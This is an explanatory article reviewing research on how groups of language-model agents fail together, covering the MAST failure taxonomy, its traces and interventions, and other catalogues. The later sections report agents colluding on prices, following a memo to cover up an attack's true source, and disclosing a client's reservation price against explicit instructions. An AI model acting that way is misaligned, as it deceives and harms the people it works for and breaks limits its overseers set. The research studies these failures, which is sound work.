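# Failures That Arise from Interaction Between Language Model Agents

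## What makes a failure one of interaction

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, become agents when people give them instructions, tools and permission to act, for example to book travel or to write and run code. Some agents work in groups, where they pass work from one to the next, argue over an answer, or act at the same time in the same market or set of files. These groups fail in ways that tests of each agent alone tend to miss. Researchers disagree about how many of those failures careful study of the individual agents could have predicted.

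In a hypothetical case, a school uses three agents to order packed lunches for a trip. The first counts 120 children in the parents' replies but reports 132, because a few families always answer late. The second adds a tenth to the number it receives, since boxes get lost or squashed, and reports 145. The third can buy only in crates of twenty, so it orders 160. The school pays for forty lunches that nobody eats. A reviewer who looked at any one agent's work would probably approve it. The waste comes from running the three agents in sequence and passing only a number between them.

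### Agents and their wiring

An *agent* is a language model with instructions, a memory of its conversation and the ability to act, for example by calling a tool or sending a message. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into the model, a harness (software that turns the model's text into actions and returns the results as new text) and a scaffold (further software such as tools and memory). The harness runs a loop in which the agent plans a step, takes it and observes what happened. The model therefore only partly determines what an agent does. Two agents that run the same model can have different instructions, and even two copies with identical instructions can act differently once their conversations differ.

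A *multi-agent system* is several agents that exchange messages or share an environment, whether or not they share a goal. One agent must be able to affect what another does or knows, and a file that both can edit is enough for that. A *handoff* is the point at which one agent passes work or information to another. Reid and colleagues illustrate how a handoff can affect the outcome. A company chatbot sends a contractor's travel request to a booking agent as a sentence of plain text, which is accurate but omits the departure airport. The booking agent assumes, as it usually does, that the traveler is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the handoff is a form instead, the empty airport field stops the booking until the chatbot has asked for the airport.

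The *wiring*, also called topology, is who can send what to whom, in what order, and what the agents share. The school's agents form a pipeline, in which each sees only what the one before it passed on. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the other common arrangements. A supervisor can split a task among workers and merge what they return. The workers generally do not see the whole task, so a bad split affects all of them. In an open discussion, agents with different specialities talk without a central coordinator until they have an answer, which leaves them prone to groupthink. Agents can also have separate ongoing jobs, such as personnel and finance, in a shared environment. These agents may seldom exchange messages but still conflict over a limited budget.

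Businesses connect agents less often than one might expect from the research literature. The industry representatives whom Reid and colleagues consulted for the 2026 report rarely did so by design. The main exception was coding tools that start worker agents for parts of a job. When customer-service systems had several agents, often only one was active at a time, and it received the full context from the previous one. Much of the experimental evidence therefore concerns groups of agents that are more tightly coupled than those in a typical company.

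### The formal picture

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, represent a multi-agent system as a tuple of seven elements: the agents, the possible states of their environment, the actions open to each agent, a rule for how actions change the state, what each agent can observe, who may message whom at each moment, and what each agent is trying to achieve. Each agent is a *policy*, πᵢ, a function that takes the agent's history hᵢ (everything it has observed, received and done so far) and returns a probability for each action it might take next. The policy returns probabilities because a language model may answer the same input differently each time.

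If sending a message counts as an action, the chance of any particular run of the whole group, from a given starting state, is a long product:

P(run) = ∏ₜ [ ∏ᵢ πᵢ(aᵢ,ₜ | hᵢ,ₜ) ] × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Each step t contributes the product of the probabilities that the agents' policies gave to the actions they took, multiplied by the probability T that the world moved from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁ in response. For simplicity, this assumes that the state determines what each agent observes. The wiring affects this product only through the histories, because it determines whose messages end up in hᵢ. Rewiring the group leaves every policy unchanged but changes the inputs the policies receive.

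This assumes that the policies stay fixed. Huang and colleagues also allow for a stage in which agents adapt to what happened in earlier rounds. If adapting involves retraining the model, rather than only lengthening its history, the policies themselves change and earlier measurements no longer apply.

### A test for interaction failures

An *interaction failure* is one that disappears or changes markedly when the same agents work alone or are connected differently. Since agents behave differently from run to run, testing for one requires comparing failure rates over many runs of each setup. The school's surplus clearly qualifies, because connecting the first agent directly to the third reduces the order from 160 to 140, though neither agent has changed.

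*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same boundary, excluding any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. Huang and colleagues apply the test in their experiments by varying only features of the interaction while keeping roles, prompts and goals fixed.

A blunter form of the test is to remove the other agents. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) reports on seven agents that ran both as a group and one at a time. In the group, 64.3% of messages showed at least one of five traits, including agreeing and taking the lead. Alone, 4.2% did, and four of the traits disappeared. Some of that difference was inevitable, since an agent with nobody to agree with cannot agree. The fifth trait, a label for technical content, is better evidence of an effect of interaction because an agent can produce such content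 alone, and it fell from 39% to 4%. None of these traits is a failure, but removing the other agents will create the same difficulty when testing for failures. Keeping all the agents and changing how they are connected avoids it.

The test gives a mixed result for some failures. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report describes a hypothetical case in which a forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K, and a purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000. On its own, the forecasting agent would still misread the chart, but there would be no mistaken order. Many of the failures in the 2026 report are also errors by one agent that spread or grow. For these, it seems best to apply the test separately to the original error and to its consequences.

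A failure of interaction can still be foreseeable. Hammond and colleagues took two copies of GPT-3.5 and trained one on the American rule of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and the other on the Indian rule of pulling left. On the same simulated road, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, while two copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. This comparison changes the agents but not how they are connected; a stricter control would have paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Each model drives correctly by the rules it learned, so the fault lies in the pairing. Yet testing each model alone would have shown that one pulls left and the other right, and anyone who knew they would share a road could have predicted the failure.

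A statistical approach can also test whether a group has any joint structure. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should not call a team more than the sum of its parts without a formal test of this kind. The method takes the information that agents' current moves carry about later ones and separates what single agents provide from what appears only in combination. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied it to a guessing game in which ten agents each propose a whole number and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents cannot message each other, and the only feedback is "too high" or "too low". Even so, when the prompts gave each agent a persona and told it to think about what the others might do, their guesses came to complement one another. Shared feedback is evidently enough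 for agents to interact. But the measure does not distinguish useful coordination from harmful coordination, or show whether someone who knew the agents could have predicted either.

### Three ways to understand an agent in isolation

People who say that one can, or cannot, predict a group from its members in isolation often mean different things by it.

*Weight-level analysis*, usually called mechanistic interpretability, studies a model's parameters and internal activations rather than only its inputs and outputs. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) lists circuits and features among its main objects of study. Circuits are parts of the network that carry out a recognisable procedure, such as copying, and features are directions in the space of activations that represent a concept. In principle, the weights contain everything the model contributes to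 the policy for every possible history, but nobody can read this directly from them. Analysts instead choose some inputs, run the model and examine its activations. According to the same paper, most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. An analysis that uses only inputs without peers doesn't examine how the network handles peers.

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of work can explain the failures of groups. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that explanations of single components can show why an agent chose an action at a given moment, but not why a whole sequence of steps failed. *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (2025) argues nearly the opposite, that looking inside the models exposes where failures begin. It acknowledges that this analysis is hard to scale to large populations and that the findings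 may not carry over to other system designs.

A *solo test* is much simpler. It gives an agent its task with no messages from other agents in the input and examines the output. This is the normal way to evaluate a model, and Hammond and colleagues complain that today's systems are "developed and tested in isolation". In terms of the product above, solo tests sample the policy only at histories that contain no messages from other agents.

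A *peer-response test* also examines one agent alone, but gives it the kind of messages that other agents might send. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, did this with simulated users of a social network. They told a single agent how many accounts it follows and how many of those supported a post, then asked whether it would share the post, 200 times for each combination of numbers. When 2 of 10 contacts supported the post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 did, the same fraction, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

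The distinction between failures of interaction and failures of a single agent matters because failures of interaction are hard to predict from solo tests. A group gives an agent inputs that those tests never contain. An agent may answer a question correctly nearly every time when asked alone, but its score is a poor guide to how it will answer after seeing three peers confidently give wrong answers. There is some reason to expect trouble, as Reid and colleagues point out in their 2026 report that developers generally train models to be agreeable to one user at a time, and that agents tend to treat requests from other agents as properly authorised.

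Peer-response tests are limited in practice by the number of things a peer might say. Baumann and Starnini needed about two million queries per post to cover agents with up to 155 contacts, even though everything an agent learns about its peers in their set-up reduces to two whole numbers. Agents in working systems send each other paragraphs and remember them, so a test would have far more possible inputs to cover.

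### Two opposed claims

Huang and colleagues define emergent multi-agent risks as collective failures that arise from interaction and "cannot be predicted from any single agent in isolation". They add that safeguards fitted to individual agents will not prevent these failures. Reid and colleagues similarly write in their 2025 report that "A collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents." In a later report, they make the weaker claim that no single agent's design *fully* predicts what the system does.

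The product formula is an argument against this. A group consists only of its agents and their connections, set in some environment, so someone who knew all of these well enough could calculate the probability of any outcome without running the group. Baumann and Starnini did something close to this. They put the measured responses of one agent into a calculation over the network, and it reproduced quite closely how far posts spread in full simulations. They acknowledge that this is expected when agents have no memory and see only two numbers, and they tested only one small model with one prompt. Their result shows that such a calculation can work in a setting designed to allow it.

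The two claims conflict less than they seem to. Read strictly, Huang and colleagues' claim is true almost by definition, because no study of the second lunch agent alone reveals how many other agents add a margin of their own. The more interesting version is that the failure would still be a surprise even with good tests of every agent and a full diagram of how they are connected. The formula rules this out in principle but not in practice. There may be far too many possible histories to test. Small errors in the measured policies may grow when each agent's reaction sets off the next, as happened among trading programs in the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. And sometimes the only way to learn which messages the agents will send each other may be to run the system.

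For any recorded failure, we can ask how little we would have needed to know to predict it. Solo tests might have been enough, or we might also have needed to know the wiring, as with the lunches and the two drivers. Other failures might have required peer-response tests as well, or a run of the whole group. The answer is often uncertain because researchers seldom write down a prediction before they run the group, and a failure that surprised them may still have been predictable.

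## MAST, a catalogue of failures built from recorded runs

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read records of failed runs from seven open-source systems and sorted the failures into types. This method can find failures that nobody predicted. The resulting catalogue, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), lists fourteen *failure modes*, or recurring ways for a run to go wrong. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and other researchers have since applied MAST to newer models.

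### How the researchers built it

Of the seven systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT simulate software companies, with agents that play roles such as programmer and tester. In HyperAgent, a planner directs agents that search, edit and run code. AppWorld is a simulated set of everyday apps, for which Cemri and colleagues built a team with a supervisor and one specialist agent per app. Magentic-One and OpenManus are general assistants. AG2 is a toolkit for building conversations between agents, which the researchers used mainly for maths problems.

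The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. Each system faced different tasks, so these rates cannot be used to rank them. One set of tasks was to write programs such as Tic-Tac-Toe and Sudoku, which the researchers chose because they expected the systems to find them fairly easy.

Six experts read 150 *traces* from five of the systems. A trace is the full record of a run, including messages, tool calls and outputs. The experts used grounded theory, a method from the social sciences in which researchers start without hypotheses, write short labels beside what they observe (open coding), and keep comparing and merging the labels until new material adds nothing. Each expert spent more than 20 hours on this. Even if they divided the traces up, they had about 50 minutes for each. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines, so the experts can't have read every line closely.

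Three annotators then tested whether different people would apply the labels in the same way. In each of three rounds they labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of decisions on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. A kappa of 1.0 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators reached 0.88, but they had adjusted the definitions together, so people who took no part in those discussions might agree less. In a further round on two systems not used to build the catalogue, human agreement was 0.79.

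Labelling all 1,642 traces by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used OpenAI's o1, giving it the definitions, a few worked examples and one trace at a time. Against the human labels, o1 had an accuracy of 94% and a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which would be about 74% here because most modes are absent from most traces. The model missed 23% of the labels that humans had given, and 17% of the labels it gave were ones that humans had not. This check used at most 21 traces, the number that the three annotators had labelled together.

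AG2, MetaGPT and ChatDev account for 83% of the 1,642 traces, while HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus contribute only 30 each. The runs used GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open coding models. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

### The fourteen modes

The shares below come from the October 2025 version of the paper.

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
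|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | An agent breaks the stated requirements of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent oversteps its assigned role, for example by acting like another agent | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent needlessly repeats steps already completed | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | Recent exchanges drop out and the agent goes back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
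| | Unaware of termination conditions | An agent does not recognise when the work should stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.35%) | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without good reason and may lose its progress | 2.2% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information instead of asking | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts away from its goal | 7.4% |
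| | Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something it has that could affect another agent's decisions | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent has told it, or gives it too little weight | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action does not follow from its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have exchanged what they need or met the objective | 6.2% |
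| | No or incomplete verification | The agents skip some or all checks of the result | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | The agents check something and fail to validate it properly | 9.1% |

The shares add up to 100% even though one run can have several labels, so they seem to be shares of all the labels given. The 15.7% for step repetition therefore does not mean that 15.7% of runs contained it. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one of the open models, 96 out of 100 ChatDev runs contained step repetition.

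The shares also depend on the tasks, so a different mix of tasks and systems would have produced different shares. When Cemri and colleagues kept the system and model fixed and changed only the problems, the average number of system design labels per run rose from 0.53 on school-level maths to 1.19 on olympiad problems.

### Two failures followed through their traces

In the AppWorld team, the supervisor holds the user's passwords and contact details, and each specialist holds the documentation for its own app. One run required logging in to a phone app. The phone agent had access to the required username format but did not tell the supervisor, and the supervisor did not ask. The login failed repeatedly, and the task failed. MAST labels this information withholding, though nothing in the account suggests that the agent withheld the format on purpose.

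Together, the two agents had all the information they needed. A single agent with both the passwords and the documentation could still have misread a rule, but it would not have depended on a message from another agent. This looks like an interaction failure, although Cemri and colleagues do not report rerunning the task with one agent. Testing the phone agent alone would probably have found nothing wrong, because its knowledge of the app was correct. The risk is visible in the system's design, which gives the rule to one agent and the username to another. A peer-response test could have measured how often this leads to failure, by sending the phone agent badly formed usernames many times and counting how often it replied with the rule.

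In Reid and colleagues' travel example, a form with a required airport field prevents the mistake. Cemri and colleagues doubt that this kind of remedy is enough, because standard message formats govern how agents exchange information. The agents in their traces could already communicate freely and still failed to work out what the others needed to know. A form helps if its designer knows in advance which fact will matter. That is easy for a username format but may not be possible for a finding that turns up halfway through debugging a program.

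The other case comes from ChatDev, which assigns each step of a software project to a pair of agents, who talk until either sends an agreed marker to end the conversation. In some traces, the agent playing chief product officer ended its discussion with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the constraints on the program, and without the chief executive's agreement. Cemri and colleagues class this as disobeying the role specification, because a subordinate made a decision that belonged to its superior.

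The product officer may not have disobeyed anything, since ChatDev's rules allowed either agent to end a conversation. The chief executive's original prompt described the job in general terms and did not mention ending conversations. The researchers added that authority only when they rewrote the prompt. If so, much of the fault lay in the rules for how the agents interacted. Reading those rules would have shown that a subordinate could end a discussion, but not how often it would happen.

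### Which modes need a second agent

Only two of the fourteen modes, information withholding and ignoring another agent's input, require a second agent by definition, and together they make up 2.75% of the labels. A lone agent can show all the others, such as repeating steps, drifting off its task, missing the point at which it should stop or approving its own bad work. Cemri and colleagues do not make this count, and a reader could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. An agent working alone with a user can disobey its role, reset a conversation or fail to ask for clarification, but these failures probably matter more in a team. Including them brings the total to 13.25%.

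The category called inter-agent misalignment is less about relations between agents than its name suggests. Its largest mode, reasoning-action mismatch, makes up two-fifths of the category and is defined as a mismatch between a single agent's reasoning and its own action.

Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, provide more direct evidence. They applied MAST's labels to a single agent that diagnosed faults in cloud computing systems by alternating between reasoning and tool calls. They compared three models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Step repetition was the most common label for all three, and reasoning-action mismatch was also among the most common. Both modes clearly arise without any peers. (The overall percentages that Jha and colleagues print beside the taxonomy match the original ones almost to the last decimal place. They probably come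 from the earlier paper and should not count as a second measurement.)

However, the 2.75% figure does not measure how much interaction contributed to the failures, because a failure mode that a lone agent can show may still have come from interaction in a particular run. In one AG2 trace, the assistant correctly replied that a problem about ribbon and gift bows lacked the information needed to solve it. The other participant told it to keep solving the problem, and the two repeated this exchange several times. Cemri and colleagues label this unawareness of when to stop, but a lone assistant would presumably have stopped after its first answer.

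The other participant in that run sent the same message each time, which looks more like a script than a model. AG2 runs make up over a third of the collection, and if that participant was a script, many of them may be closer to one agent being automatically prompted to continue than to a team.

The annotators also seem to have labelled similar events differently. In one HyperAgent run, an agent called the Navigator was investigating a bug in a plotting library. It thought of a possible fix but sent the Planner only the relevant code, and the researchers labelled this information withholding. In another run, on a different bug, the Navigator again worked out a fix and sent the Planner only the location and some code, but they labelled this reasoning-action mismatch. Only the first run adds to the count of failures that need a second agent, so 2.75% is probably too low. Cemri and colleagues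 acknowledge that some modes with similar symptoms tend to occur together, with correlations of up to 0.63, and that the automatic annotator may therefore confuse them.

### Labels and causes

A label records that something happened during a run, but it does not establish that this caused the run to fail. Jha and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of their single agent. With Gemini 3 Flash, step repetition appeared in 71% of one group and 59% of the other. An agent investigating a fault may need to repeat some steps, so repetition is a weak sign of trouble even though it is the most common label.

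Incorrect verification distinguished failed runs from successful ones much better. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Even this difference doesn't show that poor checking caused the failures. An agent can approve a wrong answer only if there is one, so some of the association follows from the definition.

Cemri and colleagues made a similar comparison with ChatDev and MetaGPT. In ChatDev, step repetition occurred in 20% of both successful and failed runs. They describe some other modes, including information withholding, as more "fatal" because those appeared almost exclusively in failed runs. But the percentages imply that there were only 30 runs of each system and that information withholding occurred in one failed run of each, which is too few to support a claim about which modes are fatal.

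A failure mode that requires two agents may still have little to do with why a run failed. In one trace, an agent had to work out how much longer a painter would need to finish 12 rooms at seven hours each, with five already painted. It correctly found that the remaining seven rooms would take 49 hours, but then subtracted the 35 hours already worked and answered 14. Another agent sent it a correct solution with the answer 49. The first agent criticised that solution, rated its confidence in the criticism as 10 out of 10, and kept its own answer.

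The researchers labelled this run as ignoring another agent's input and as incorrect verification. But the first agent made its mistake before it heard from any other agent, and it would have been just as wrong alone. It had a chance to correct the mistake during the exchange and did not. The run is therefore not an interaction failure, although the label "ignoring another agent's input" applies only when there is a second agent.

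Later work has tried to trace failed runs back to a particular agent and step. Cemri and colleagues instead changed two of the systems and ran them again.

### Changing the system while keeping the model

For ChatDev, the researchers first rewrote the prompts to let only superior agents end a conversation and to tell the test engineer to look for unusual cases. On a set of 32 small programs, including a chess game and a body mass index calculator, the success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. The researchers credit this gain of 9.4 percentage points to clearer roles, though the extra testing instruction may have contributed.

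The researchers also changed ChatDev's workflow, which had been a sequence of phases with no way back to an earlier one. In the new version, the work repeated until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program satisfied all the reviews, up to a maximum number of rounds. The success rate was 40.6%, 15.6 percentage points above the original. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers attribute a gain of the same size to checking the program against the task's overall goal. They appear to be describing the same change.

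Every version used GPT-4o, so these gains did not come from a better model. They are also small, with the three versions solving 8, 11 and 13 of the 32 programs. With only 32 programs, chance alone would typically move a success rate by about 8 percentage points, and the researchers do not report repeated runs for ChatDev. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems, the original version already scored 89.6%, and the new ones scored 90.3% and 91.5%.

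The evidence from AG2 is firmer because the researchers repeated each test six times on 200 maths problems. With GPT-4, a better-organised prompt with a section on verification raised the score from 84.75% to 89.75%. Splitting the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier gave 85.50%, which was not a statistically significant gain. With GPT-4o, however, both changes added nearly five points, and both gains were significant.

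### Better models or better wiring

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better underlying models will not be enough to remove all the failures in their catalogue. They argue by analogy with human organisations, where capable people can still fail catastrophically if the structure is bad. They also cite their own interventions, which raised success by improving the system's design without changing the model.

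The interventions show that design matters, but they do not show how its effect compares with that of a better model. Even the best version of ChatDev failed on 19 of the 32 programs. Cemri and colleagues also argue that agents need a better grasp of what other agents know, and suggest that developers might have to train models for this. Such training would improve the model itself, so their position is less one-sided than the conjecture suggests.

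Their own data allow a rough test. They ran two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the much smaller CodeLlama-7B, in both ChatDev and MetaGPT, with 100 runs of each combination. Adding up the labels they report gives these totals:

| Model | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 293 | 213 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 801 | 580 |

Replacing the weaker model with the stronger one cut the number of labels by a factor of 2.7 in both systems. Switching from ChatDev to MetaGPT cut it by a factor of 1.4 with either model. The choice of model mattered more in this comparison, but CodeLlama-7B is very weak for this work, and the gap between two strong models would probably be smaller. The number of labels is also only a rough guide to how many tasks a system completes.

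The failure modes have different causes. Task derailment occurred in 133 of the 200 runs with CodeLlama-7B and in 9 of the 200 with Qwen, so a better model nearly removed it. But with Qwen, agents failed to recognise when to stop in 94 ChatDev runs and 3 MetaGPT runs, while 1 ChatDev run and 47 MetaGPT runs ended too early. The system largely determined which of these opposite errors occurred. The conjecture seems right for modes of this kind and doubtful for modes like derailment.

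Experiments with newer models also give mixed support. Jha and colleagues replaced their free-running agent with a design in which ordinary software chooses which component of the cloud system to examine next and keeps track of the conclusions, while the model judges one component at a time. The share of true root causes found in at least two of three attempts rose from 11.4% to 88.6% with GPT-5.1, and from 74.3% to 94.3% with Gemini 3 Flash. When the researchers instead put the same procedure into the original agent's prompt, the shares fell to 2.9% and 0%. They were testing their own design, which did not involve a team of agents. Still, changes this large make it hard to argue that newer models have made design unimportant.

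*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to a pair of agents. Gemini 3 Flash did the work, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro could only give advice. The researchers kept both models fixed and varied the rule for when to ask for advice. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects, Gemini 3 Flash solved 18% of the tasks alone and 48% when a separately trained controller decided when to consult Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone solved 62%, more than any combination of the two, but cost about twice as much as the version with the controller.

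The remaining failures were quite unlike those in the original catalogue. Ignoring another agent's input accounted for 17.3% of them across the experiments, compared with 1.9% in the data that Cemri and colleagues collected. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Sowietzki and colleagues looked only at failed runs and gave each one a single main label. The differences between their own set-ups are more informative. On the software tasks, ignored input was the main label for none of the failures when the coordinating model chose when to consult, which it rarely did. The share was 16% when the pair consulted at random moments, 58% with the trained controller, and 71% when the pair consulted at every opportunity, up to ten times.

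Some of this pattern is inevitable. An agent that receives no advice cannot ignore any, and as advice prevents other failures, ignored advice accounts for a larger share of those that remain. But the number of failed runs with this label also rose, from roughly 17 under the random rule to roughly 45 under the trained controller, although the two requested similar amounts of advice (about 2.5 and 2.8 consultations per run). Timing may explain the increase, because the controller made over half its requests just before the agent submitted its work, when the agent was most likely to disregard advice.

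Human reviewers confirmed that the agent had received relevant advice in these runs and had not acted on it. They could not establish that following the advice would have solved the task. Nobody seems to have predicted the problem, but a peer-response test could probably have found it. A researcher could stop Gemini 3 Flash when it was about to submit, show it a message from an adviser, and count how often it revised its work. The results would have been much more reassuring if the test had been run at an earlier stage, or on the customer service tasks where Sowietzki and colleagues found that the agent ignored less than 7% of the advice.

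## Other catalogues, and whether a failure can be traced to one agent

MAST's fourteen failure modes came from seven systems in which the agents worked together on one user's task. Catalogues that other researchers built from other material overlap with MAST less than one would expect if agents had a fixed set of ways to fail. Experts who read the same failed run often disagree about which step to blame.

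### Catalogues built from argument and precedent

Hammond and colleagues use theory and past incidents to sort failures by what the agents want. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together, as with the two drivers trained on different countries' rules. In conflict, agents have different goals and fail to cooperate when they should. Collusion is cooperation that harms others, such as price fixing. The report also lists seven risk factors that make these failures more likely: unequal information, the structure of the network, the traits that training and competition reward, feedback that destabilises the system, agents' difficulty in trusting one another, goals or abilities that only the group has, and new openings for attackers.

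Reid and colleagues' 2025 report covers a narrower set of systems, in which one organisation controls every agent. It lists six failure modes:

- One agent's unreliable behaviour cascades through the others.
- Agents misread one another's messages, or leave out something important.
- Many agents that share a model fail in the same way (monoculture collapse).
- Agents reinforce one another's mistakes instead of correcting them.
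- Agents misjudge what the others know or intend.
- Agents pursue their own jobs at the organisation's expense.

These catalogues give no frequencies, and they may include failure modes that no one has recorded in practice. But they cover failures that MAST's method would miss. Suppose an insurer runs a hundred agents on one model, and all of them misread the same clause in a policy. Each trace shows one agent making an ordinary mistake, so an annotator who labels one trace at a time has no reason to suspect that the other agents made it too.

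### How the choice of systems shapes a catalogue

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) sorts 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs, into 65 types. Each of MAST's fourteen modes matches at least one type, but 63% of the GitHub failures and 67% of those from papers belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. The 63% is a rough figure, because when Li and colleagues read 50 of the GitHub failures individually, they judged that MAST could not express 39 of them, while the comparison by type had given 33.

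Many of the additional failures have little to do with how the agents behaved. Li and colleagues attribute 47.5% of the GitHub failures mainly to conditions outside the agent, such as a web service that is down or has changed its interface. An agent that sends a valid request to a broken service has done nothing wrong, but it may get the same error message as an agent that invents an argument for a tool call. In the formula for the probability of a run, a broken service belongs to T, the rule for how the world responds to actions, so studying the agents' neural networks or a diagram of who messages whom would not predict it.

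The two sources also differ sharply from each other, as these shares of the failures from each source show:

| Type of failure | Research papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| External tool or service fails | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Agent misuses a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Agent misinterprets what it perceives | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Agent plans badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |

Programmers probably report crashes and broken connections more readily than an agent's poor plan, which may leave no error message. Li and colleagues therefore treat the shares as a measure of which failures are visible in each source, not of how often agents fail in each way. The GitHub material also ends in mid-2025, so it largely predates current models.

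*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act for different *principals*, the people or organisations they work for. Each agent ran in its own isolated environment with private documents and credentials, and could reach the others only by message. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, vehicle sales and contract negotiations, with recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They tagged the traces mostly automatically, checked the important tags by hand, and identified twenty failure modes.

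Seven of the twenty have no counterpart in MAST. In one of these, an agent declares that a document is unavailable when a colleague on its contact list holds it. In another, two parties to the same deal file conflicting records. Others have a counterpart, but with a different meaning. MAST counts withholding information as a failure, whereas an agent negotiating for a client often has a duty to withhold it. In one lease negotiation, the seller's agent disclosed its reservation price of $350,000, the limit of what it would accept, while confirming the agreed terms. Its instructions expressly prohibited this, but the deal still passed every check on the outcome.

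Shekkizhar and colleagues report that three MAST modes disappear when each agent has its own context: step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset. This is doubtful for step repetition, which was the most common label in Jha and colleagues' study of a single agent with its own context. One of the twenty new modes also includes a kind of repetition, in which an agent keeps asking another agent for something it has been told is unavailable. The catalogue covers only failures that come from separating the agents and deliberately leaves out general weaknesses of the models, so step repetition probably still happens in these systems but falls outside the catalogue's scope.

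The catalogue also depends on which scenarios were used. In the security scenarios, one agent received a private memo telling it to cover up the true source of an attack, and some agents followed the memo even after seeing evidence against it. This became the failure mode "instruction over evidence". In the simulated vehicle market, some buyers' agents colluded, but only when their instructions encouraged it.

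In one of the modes, seen in the legal scenarios, a lead agent often contacted none of the colleagues on its list, even though some of them held documents it needed. Whether it contacted them depended mainly on whether the task description said what they held. This failure requires a second agent to ask, but it occurs before any other agent sends a message, so a test of the lead agent alone would find it if that agent had the same contact list.

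### What counts as one failure

Two catalogues can also disagree about the same event. Suppose a payment service changes its interface, and an agent repeats the same rejected request until its time runs out. MAST would label this as step repetition. Li and colleagues, who split each report into separate faults before labelling them, would record the changed interface as an external failure and might also record the retries as a failure of the agent to monitor itself. The same run could then add to the share of external failures in their catalogue and to the share of system design failures in MAST.

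In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) assign failure labels to whole debates. Several agents answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own over a number of rounds. The researchers collected 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer, and each debate could have several labels. Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94.9% of the debates, and failures in how the group reached its decision appeared in 83.4%.

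These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that groups fail mainly because they do not correct themselves. The first figure could hardly have been low, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has by definition not recovered from whatever went wrong. The figures also depend on the choice of debates, since the researchers left out the 332 failed runs that ended after one round.

Pitre and colleagues' comparison with successful debates is more informative. They had a language model label 500 debates that ended correctly, without telling it the outcome, and it found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Persistent misframing of the question appeared in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones, and premature agreement appeared in 20% of successful debates and 71% of failed ones. A catalogue that covers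 only failed runs would list reasoning errors as a frequent problem without showing that they are just as frequent in successful ones. The comparison doesn't prove that early agreement causes failure, because quick agreement on a right answer is less likely to look premature.

### A separate catalogue for each system

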